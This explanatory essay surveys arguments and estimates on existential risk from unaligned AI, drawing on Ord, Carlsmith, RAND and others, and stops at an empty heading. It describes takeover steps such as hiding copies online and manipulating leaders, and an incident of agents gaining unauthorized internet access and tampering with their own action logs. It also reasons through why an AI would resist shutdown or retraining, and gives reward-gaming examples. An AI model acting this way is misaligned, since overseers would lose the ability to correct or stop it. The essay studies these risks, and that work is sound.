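# Why unaligned AI is ranked as the highest existential risk, and how much is known about it

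## What existential risk, unaligned AI and "highest" mean

An existential risk is a danger to the whole of humanity's future, not just to one country or generation. Researchers study such risks as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The best-known ranking is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, higher than for any other danger he considered. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he saw no clear reason to raise or lower that estimate.

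Ord also conceded in the book that the case for existential risk from AI is speculative, more so than for any other major risk he discussed. His 1 in 10 is the degree of belief he thinks the available evidence warrants. It cannot be a frequency, because an event that would happen only once has no past instances to count. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he described the figures as his own subjective estimates, accurate to within an order of magnitude. He did not expect the book's arguments to compel any reader to accept the same numbers. He published them because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

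### Existential catastrophe

In Ord's definition an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is anything that threatens such a catastrophe, and the same term serves for the probability that one occurs. Ord distinguishes three forms:

- extinction, after which there are no humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilization never returns;
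- unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues in a permanently terrible condition.

Ord uses "humanity" broadly. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that he does not mean to exclude animals, the environment or any beings that might one day succeed *Homo sapiens*.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, not to the moment when people die. In his asteroid example, the catastrophe occurs on the last date when a deflection mission or a food stockpile could still have saved humanity. By this definition, an AI catastrophe could occur years before anyone noticed any harm.

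Forecasters define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Unlike an existential catastrophe, it can be identified from the number of deaths without judging the long-run effects. Covid-19 was neither, and Ord's figure of more than 25 million deaths is about 0.3% of the world's population.

"Potential" is a vague word to hang a definition on, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tried to make it exact. One option is to equate humanity's potential with the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects this, because very little ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, yet the dictatorship is plainly the sort of event the term exists to describe. Her preferred measure is expected value,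 the average value of all the futures that might follow, each weighted by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is a large fraction, for which Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. The event must destroy at least that fraction of the expected value that extinction would destroy. It must also cause the loss, not just reveal it. If a regime secretly makes itself permanent, the catastrophe is the takeover, not the public's later discovery of it.

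Suppose the present expected value of the future is 100 and its value after extinction is 0. A war then kills half of humanity, more than four billion people, and recovery takes two centuries. If the future would otherwise have lasted ten thousand years, and those two centuries have no value, the loss is 2 points out of 100. The war kills five times as many people as the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it is not an existential catastrophe. Enough doubt about recovery would change that, but a 10% chance that civilization never recovers brings the loss to only about 12 points, still far below either threshold. Such a war would naturally be described as carrying an existential risk of about 10%.

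In the other case, people permanently lose control of the world to AI systems, but nobody is hurt or killed. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what the systems do next. It is not one if people go on to live well and the expected value of the future is 90, but it is if the systems pursue nothing of worth and the value falls to 5. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is 47.5 and the loss is 52.5, which exceeds the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

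Most readers would not go as far as Greaves, who thinks that even a takeover by AI without feelings, followed by human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then creates large numbers of other beings who live very good lives. Someone who values self-government in itself will judge the painless takeover to be much worse, and Greaves's framework can take losses of that kind into account. Ord's view is somewhere in between. He thinks a permanent loss of control could easily be an existential catastrophe but that, with luck, the outcome might be decent, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% covers losing control "in a negative way". Two people can therefore agree on how likely an AI takeover is and still disagree about how much existential risk it carries.

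All of this assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that this does not clearly follow from some theories of population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value lives that may never begin. People who hold those theories would need a different measure.

### Advanced AI and unaligned AI

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Many writers divide advanced AI into two levels. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that level, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

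AI is unaligned, or misaligned, when it pursues goals that its developers or humanity at large would reject. It need not be hostile, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it need not be conscious either. They worry mainly that a system will cause harm as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources that people need. They also compare the designers to the sorcerer's apprentice, because a system may follow the objective it was given even when it recognizes that the designers meant something else.

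Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Unaligned AI is one route to that state, but public discussion tends to lump it together with others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for several of them. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what would happen if the people giving the orders changed their minds.

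In misuse, a person supplies the goal and the AI system supplies the skill, as when a terrorist gets a system to help design a pathogen. The harm would stop if the person gave up that goal. An unaligned AI system has a goal of its own to protect, so the harm would continue even if people wanted it to stop. An accident with ordinary software involves no such goal. A faulty early-warning program that reports missiles where there are none could start a nuclear war, but the program does not resist when an engineer repairs it.

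A gradual handover of power is harder to classify. Companies and governments might pass one decision after another to AI systems because their rivals are doing the same, and each system might do exactly what its owner asks. Any one owner could change course, at some loss to itself, but nobody could reverse the whole process. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that, under competition, systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to systems that do, which may threaten catastrophe even where the AI is aligned.

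These categories overlap. An AI system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is a tool of misuse, but it also pursues a goal that most of humanity would reject. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, and mentions misuse and the slow slide into AI rule as further threats. His table has only one entry for AI, and he doesn't say how much of the risk from those further threats it includes. A reader who thinks they are large, and that Ord left them out, would put the total risk from AI above his 1 in 10.

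### Three readings of "highest"

Ord ranks unaligned AI highest by probability. He puts the risk at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, the next specific danger on his list.

"Highest" can also mean that AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. Ord put all existential risk over the coming century at 1 in 6, which makes AI's share about 60%. That share is approximate because he rounded his estimates and the risks overlap. By his estimates, AI is both the most probable single cause and more than half of the total, but the first can be true without the second. If AI stood at 10% and ten other dangers at 3% each, AI would still be the most probable single cause but would make up only a quarter of the sum.

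A risk's share of the total also depends on whether indirect effects are counted. Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but he estimates that great-power war effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk, at least ten times as much. AI also has indirect effects. In his 2024 talk, Ord warned that language models could help more people engineer dangerous pathogens, which would raise the risk from pandemics but not the estimate for unaligned AI.

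The sense that matters most for policy, and for anyone choosing a career, is "most worth working on". Take a 10% risk that nobody can change and a 1% risk that a well-run program could halve. Money spent on the larger one achieves nothing. The same money spent on the smaller one removes half a percentage point of existential risk. What counts is the reduction in expected loss, where expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If both catastrophes would be about equally bad, size drops out and the comparison comes down to

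reduction = probability × fraction of the risk that the work removes

The 10% risk is the better one to work on only if the same effort could remove more than a twentieth of it. Whether work on AI alignment meets a threshold like this depends on the state of the research and the number of people already doing it, which Ord's probabilities don't measure. Somebody could therefore accept every figure in his table and still reasonably choose to work on pandemics.

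Ord's estimates also include the response he expects. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the total risk this century would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring these dangers. His estimate is 1 in 6 because he thinks people will start to take them seriously, above all AI and engineered pandemics. A danger can therefore sit lower in the table because people are likely to work on it, so a lower figure is not a reason to neglect it.

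### From philosophy to public dispute

The idea began among philosophers and changed as it spread. Nick Bostrom supplied what Greaves considers probably the most-cited definition of existential catastrophe, and Ord credits him and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the classic scenario of an AI agent that outmaneuvers humanity. Ord's book set that scenario beside other dangers and gave a probability for each. On May 30, 2023, a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader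 of Meta. They claimed less than Ord had, since their statement covered only extinction, gave no probability, and did not rank AI above the other two dangers. Ord nevertheless saw 2023 as the year when a speculative academic concern became a major topic in global governance. The general public took it up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted an accusation that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had drawn more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. This was a much stronger claim than Ord's, which allowed a century and included outcomes short of extinction. Many people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder or marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI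 doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had given much the same warning before, and a commentator in Fortune (2026) found that Coxon's version had little detail but welcomed the opportunity it gave other researchers to speak.

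## Whether advanced AI could take control from humanity

Ord's case for ranking unaligned AI highest comes down to six premises:

1. People will build advanced AI.
2. Greater intelligence will give AI greater power than humans have.
3. AI's goals may conflict with ours.
4. AI with such goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. AI could win the resulting contest and take control.
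6. Humanity would never regain control.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so a critic needs to refute only one of them. The premises about goals and power-seeking concern alignment. The other four could be false even if AI systems turned out to be hostile, since a hostile system that is weak or easy to switch off is not an existential risk.

### When advanced AI might arrive

In *The Precipice*, Ord relied on a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. Ord took these answers as a sign of what experts found plausible rather than as a timeline. The estimated dates later moved earlier. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly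 all tasks by 2047.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. The question concerned a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. This definition is a little easier to meet than that of advanced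 AI, because it leaves out physical work and compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional instead of the very best.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that the experts expected over eight months had come in under three weeks. This is stronger evidence about software than about the date of 2050, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the wider milestone.

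AI's abilities are still uneven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, and current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work. Advanced AI does not exist yet, but many people now expect it within ten years, Rendall and colleagues observe, whereas Ord wrote in 2020 that both worriers and skeptics thought it was decades away. Anyone who rejects the first premise today has to believe that progress will stall for most of a century or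 that people will halt it.

### Intelligence and power

Ord supports the second premise by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and he attributes this to our mental abilities. He argues that if people create something more intelligent than themselves, they should expect to lose their dominant position unless they have a very good plan for keeping it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a single human without education or tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of what looks like the power of intelligence may therefore be the power of culture and institutions that many people built over generations. If so, a highly intelligent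 machine would not necessarily be powerful.

The objection is stronger against a single, extremely intelligent machine than against large numbers of AI systems that learn from human culture and act together. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could form groups and use or invent technology, as people do. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) adds that millions of merely human-level systems could threaten humanity if they ran large parts of the economy and its weapons. But large numbers alone would not give AI authority over governments and armies, which depend on people following orders. People would have to hand over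 that authority, or AI would have to take it by deception or force.

Some critics doubt that reasoning, learning and creativity add up to a single quantity, intelligence, that a machine could have more of. In a reply mentioned by Cappelen and colleagues, Bostrom imagines a being that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. The speed of real hardware gives this some support. According to Carlsmith, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs through about two billion cycles.

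Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people can control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry about building more capable agents, but it doesn't show that people will build them badly.

### Rapid self-improvement

AI might also become powerful by improving itself. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". If it took only months, governments would have little time to notice and correct a problem.

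Rendall and colleagues list *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among what may be the strongest opposing arguments. The "singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad objects that the case for an explosion relies on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). If each discovery makes the next one much harder, progress can slow even while researchers improve.

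Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way to model this. Let A be the capability of AI, which recent models often measure as computational efficiency. It grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential, like money at compound interest. If r is below 1, growth is slower than that. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and, in the model, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Better AI supplies more research labor, which raises r, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. An explosion requires the extra labor to outweigh the extra difficulty.

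There is now some evidence on this. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's analysis of past progress in three subfields of AI research, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for a related measure with the same threshold of 1. If returns stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

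Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. AI research needs computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and good training data are scarcer in fields like biology than in mathematics or coding. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed to start an explosion but are probably approaching it.

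Ord's own result partly supports the skeptics. He shows that AI capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks toward zero. A large training run can now take three months or more. If every generation took three months and was ten times as capable as the last, capability would rise ten-thousandfold in a year but would never become infinite. Ord also identifies forms of growth that are faster than exponential and still never become infinite. A literal singularity is therefore less likely than the simple model implies, but AI progress could still accelerate dangerously without one.

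Thorstad's objection is weaker than it was, but it still has some force. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from a period when people did most of the research, and no one has observed what happens when AI does all of it. Even if Thorstad is right, Ord's argument still holds, because AI could overtake people slowly. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than earlier writers did. The speed mainly affects the chance that people could respond in time.

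### Whether a takeover could succeed

Ord illustrates how an AI system could take control, offering the scenario as a lower bound on what a highly intelligent system could do. The system first gets onto the internet and hides copies of itself in many places, so that nobody can delete them all. It then gains computing power, money and human helpers, all of which human criminals have obtained using only the internet. Finally, it uses these to gain global power, perhaps by improving itself, developing new technology or manipulating leaders. Ord admits that this last stage is more speculative. He cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as precedents, since they came to control large parts of the world by using words to get others to fight for them. He argues that an AI system could do the same and so would not need robots.

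In 2020 Ord wrote that no existing AI system could do any of this. The early stages now look less hypothetical. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, each with its own security test to complete, began coordinating through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorized internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. There is no comparable evidence for the final stage. Ord's precedents don't provide it either, since none of the three men controlled the whole world and a coalition of states destroyed Hitler's regime.

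The RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the most extreme outcome. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes the work for Scientific American. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They considered three means:

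- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely dispersed.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
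- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places. Deliberate mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

The team found that AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

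RAND's findings are good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about, but they are less informative about loss of control, which can be enough for an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. A system whose only goal was control would not need to aim for extinction, and it could keep people working instead of having to manage without them. It would still need physical power and some way to avoid or overcome resistance.

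Carlsmith gives several reasons to think this would be difficult too. A system that is good at hacking would face the defenses of its own time, which other AI systems might help run. A system that outperforms the best individual would not necessarily outperform the best organizations. Factories and laboratories are also hard to hide. Smaller disasters could prompt governments to act, as when countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several high-profile accidents. But Carlsmith also notes that more than thirty years of scientific agreement on climate change have not been enough to solve it.

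A critic of Cappelen and colleagues also objected that countries often have conflicting goals yet rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but argue that peace between countries relies on deterrence, which requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power. People may have no way to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than they are. This reply is strongest for superintelligence and much weaker for AI that is only slightly better than people.

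A takeover also does not require a single dominant system. Carlsmith observes that no one person rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless against humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a gradual route in which AI weakens economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. RAND's four conditions do not apply to that route because it does not require any system to plan anything.

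### Whether the loss would be permanent

Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even if AI could cause severe damage, a separate argument is needed to show that the outcome would be permanent. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why no realistic way back would remain. Handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment while people can still overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement.

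Many human tyrannies have ended when the dictator died, but Ord notes that an AI system with backup copies would be effectively immortal, which is one reason to expect its control to be permanent. Carlsmith considers whether people might share power with AI systems they could not remove, but he doubts that this would be stable. Systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep seeking more power, and they would have further opportunities to gain it while they remained.

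These arguments make a lasting loss plausible, but they do not show that control could never return. For example, rival AI systems might weaken one another and give people a chance to regain control. The premise is also harder to test than the others, because researchers can measure how well an AI system writes software but cannot run an experiment on whether a regime would last ten thousand years.

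### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith estimated the probability that the argument's conclusion will come true by 2070. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, which differ somewhat from the list above, assuming each time that all the earlier premises are true. He considers AI systems that can make plans, understand the value of power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. His definition therefore already includes the link between intelligence and power.

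| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
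| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He describes the figures as unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Recent progress in AI bears most directly on the first two premises in the table. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a total risk of about 10%. Faster progress cannot raise that total much further unless it also makes alignment harder or leaves less time to stop a misaligned system.

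The fifth premise, on whether AI could succeed, has a larger effect. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of defeating humanity. He still gives a 40% chance that damage on that scale would lead to humanity's defeat, because a world that had let things get that bad would already be in serious trouble. A reader who finds RAND's obstacles and Carlsmith's own list more convincing might put the chance at 10%, which would lower the original total to 1.3%. Putting it at 80% would raise the total to about 10%.

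### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four safeguards:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

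AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Small changes in outlook make an enormous difference:

| Chance that each safeguard works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
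|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Probability of destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's result is more than 6,500 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident. Rapid progress and heavy investment make a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would require every country to give up the advantages of better AI for thousands of years. Oversight has to last just as long, and it depends on people and tools that sometimes fail. Even a 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

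They conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. For example, someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful still leaves a 20% chance that it will. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if it did.

This does not confirm Carlsmith's 5%, because the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070 and Ord's 1 in 10 covers a century. Cappelen and colleagues also include destruction by people who misuse AI, such as terrorists, which Carlsmith leaves out. They do not count a world in which AI holds political control but people remain largely free in their personal lives.

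The two methods are mathematically the same, because a premise in an argument for catastrophe ("alignment fails") can be restated as a safeguard in a survival story ("alignment works"). Carlsmith rewrote his own argument in positive terms, deliberately keeping his figures consistent, and again got about a 5% risk. The framing matters most for people who have no firm figures. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that people in the debate usually assume humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong. Survival stories instead start by assuming destruction and identify what could prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues openly want this reversal to shift the burden of proof onto skeptics.

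The number of steps also affects the answer, even when each step gets the same probability. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might assign 50% to each step. That gives 1.6% with Carlsmith's six premises, 6.25% with the four safeguards, and 12.5% with Carlsmith's shorter version, which has three premises.

Omissions from the lists bias the two estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound on the risk he describes, because AI could take control without all his premises being true. Leonard Dung, one of Rendall's coauthors, argues that the survival-stories figure is an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way not on the list. In Dung's example, aligned AI systems keep the misaligned ones in check. If that had a 50% chance of working after everything else had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues are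 willing to add this possibility as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They also warn that it would offer less protection if the aligned systems were weaker than the misaligned ones, or if the two sides fought instead of bargaining.

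## Whether advanced AI would have goals that conflict with ours

Two premises in Ord's argument concern alignment: AI's goals may conflict with ours, and AI with such goals would seek power. Several philosophers have recently disputed the claim about power, and the rise of language models has changed the debate about goals.

### Reward functions and human values

In *The Precipice*, Ord explains the problem through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. The reward function sets how much reward each action or situation earns. In a video game it can simply be the score, but for a system that acts in the wider world, it would have to cover everything people care about.

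Developers can write a reward function themselves or have the system infer one by watching people. For example, Ord describes a drone that learns from an expert pilot to avoid obstacles and reach its destination. He doubts that either method can capture human values in full, because they are too complex and subtle to write down and behavior reveals only some of them. A pilot's ordinary flights don't show whether she would crash the drone to avoid hitting a child, because she never had to make that choice. People also disagree with one another, change their minds and are often unsure what they value, so even a perfect record of their behavior wouldn't show how to combine their values. Ord expects any near-term attempt to produce a flawed copy with important parts missing. He adds that some developers will care more about winning wars or making money than about capturing human values.

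When a reward function leaves something out, a system can earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted. Thorstad (2026) describes several cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he doubts the overall argument for AI risk. Researchers wanted one system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of one face of the red brick. The system turned the red brick instead of stacking it. Another system was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system failing in the same way. Told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials.

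### A wrong goal from a correct reward

A correct reward function does not guarantee the right goal either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that reward changes a system's internal parameters but does not necessarily become its goal. Thorstad cites an experiment that used a game with keys and chests, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows what can happen.

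An agent earns one point for each chest it opens, and each key works once. Every training level has two keys and ten chests, so an agent carrying a key soon bumps into a chest, which opens on contact. Suppose one agent has acquired the goal of opening chests and another the goal of collecting keys. Both pick up the two keys, open two chests, and score the maximum of two points, so the developers see no difference between them.

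The developers then try a level with ten keys, two distant chests and a time limit. The first agent picks up two keys, heads for the chests and scores two. The second is still collecting keys when time runs out, and scores zero.

The reward function was correct, since the developers wanted open chests and rewarded open chests. But two different goals earned the same score in training, and the second agent learned the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The second agent is still very good at finding keys. A more powerful system that kept its skills but pursued a wrong goal could do much more damage.

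Adding levels with plenty of keys would fix this particular fault, and Thorstad expects broader training to help in the same way, because fewer wrong goals will fit all the situations a system meets in training. He also points out that no known case of misgeneralization is nearly as extreme as a catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. This is a good reason not to infer from the key example that an advanced AI would try to take over the world. But developers can only train on situations they can think of and reproduce, and they cannot safely give a system a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does.

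The degree of misalignment matters too. In Thorstad's example, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighed that loss. The claim that alignment is hard is almost certainly true if it means that developers will not match a system's values to human values exactly, but it is much less clear whether they will miss by enough to cause a disaster.

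### Why different goals lead to the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the classic account of why AI might seek power. It starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent system could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and does not imply that harmful ones are likely.

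Bostrom then argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 paperclips a day and cares only about the total after 100 days.

- **Staying on.** If someone switches the system off after day 10, the total is 10,000 instead of 100,000. The system therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death.
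- **Keeping its goal.** If someone retrains it after day 10 to protect ecosystems instead, the total is again 10,000. As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, the system would compare keeping its goal with switching by asking which leads to more paperclips.
- **Acquiring resources.** A second machine, added after day 10, would bring the total to 190,000.

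The reasoning about paperclips also applies to a system that cures diseases or proves theorems, as long as its goal extends into the future and its own actions affect the result. Ord adds that people would predictably interfere with all three instrumental goals, so the system would have a reason to hide them and, eventually, to take control.

There are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own goals to make itself a more trustworthy partner, and that software able to copy itself may not care whether any one copy survives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources, because that would delay the milk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, and open-ended ones, such as maximizing pleasure. The argument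 is much stronger for open-ended goals, and they think developers have strong incentives to build such goals into AI.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that existential risk requires much more than that. He separates three claims:

- Certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
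- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The paperclip calculation shows only that power is useful. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes a single goal from an agent's whole set of goals. A system that wants both to make paperclips and to obey its operators may make more paperclips by resisting shutdown, but it would fail in its goal of obeying them.

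Pursuing power also has drawbacks. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for AI far superior to humans, taking control would bring enormous benefits and should be easy, so the drawbacks would be small. Gallow anticipates this reply and argues that anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about what the AI wants, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want.

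Both sides are partly right. Greater ability lowers an agent's risk of failure, whatever its goals are, but it doesn't make an agent that cares about people more willing to harm them. Someone who thinks robbery is wrong won't be swayed by a perfect plan for robbing a bank. Thorstad's criticism still leaves room for the claim that if an AI has lasting goals and cares little about human control, it would probably seek power when it could do so with little risk or effort. The argument then depends mainly on how likely training is to produce AI that cares so little about human control.

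### Counting possible goals

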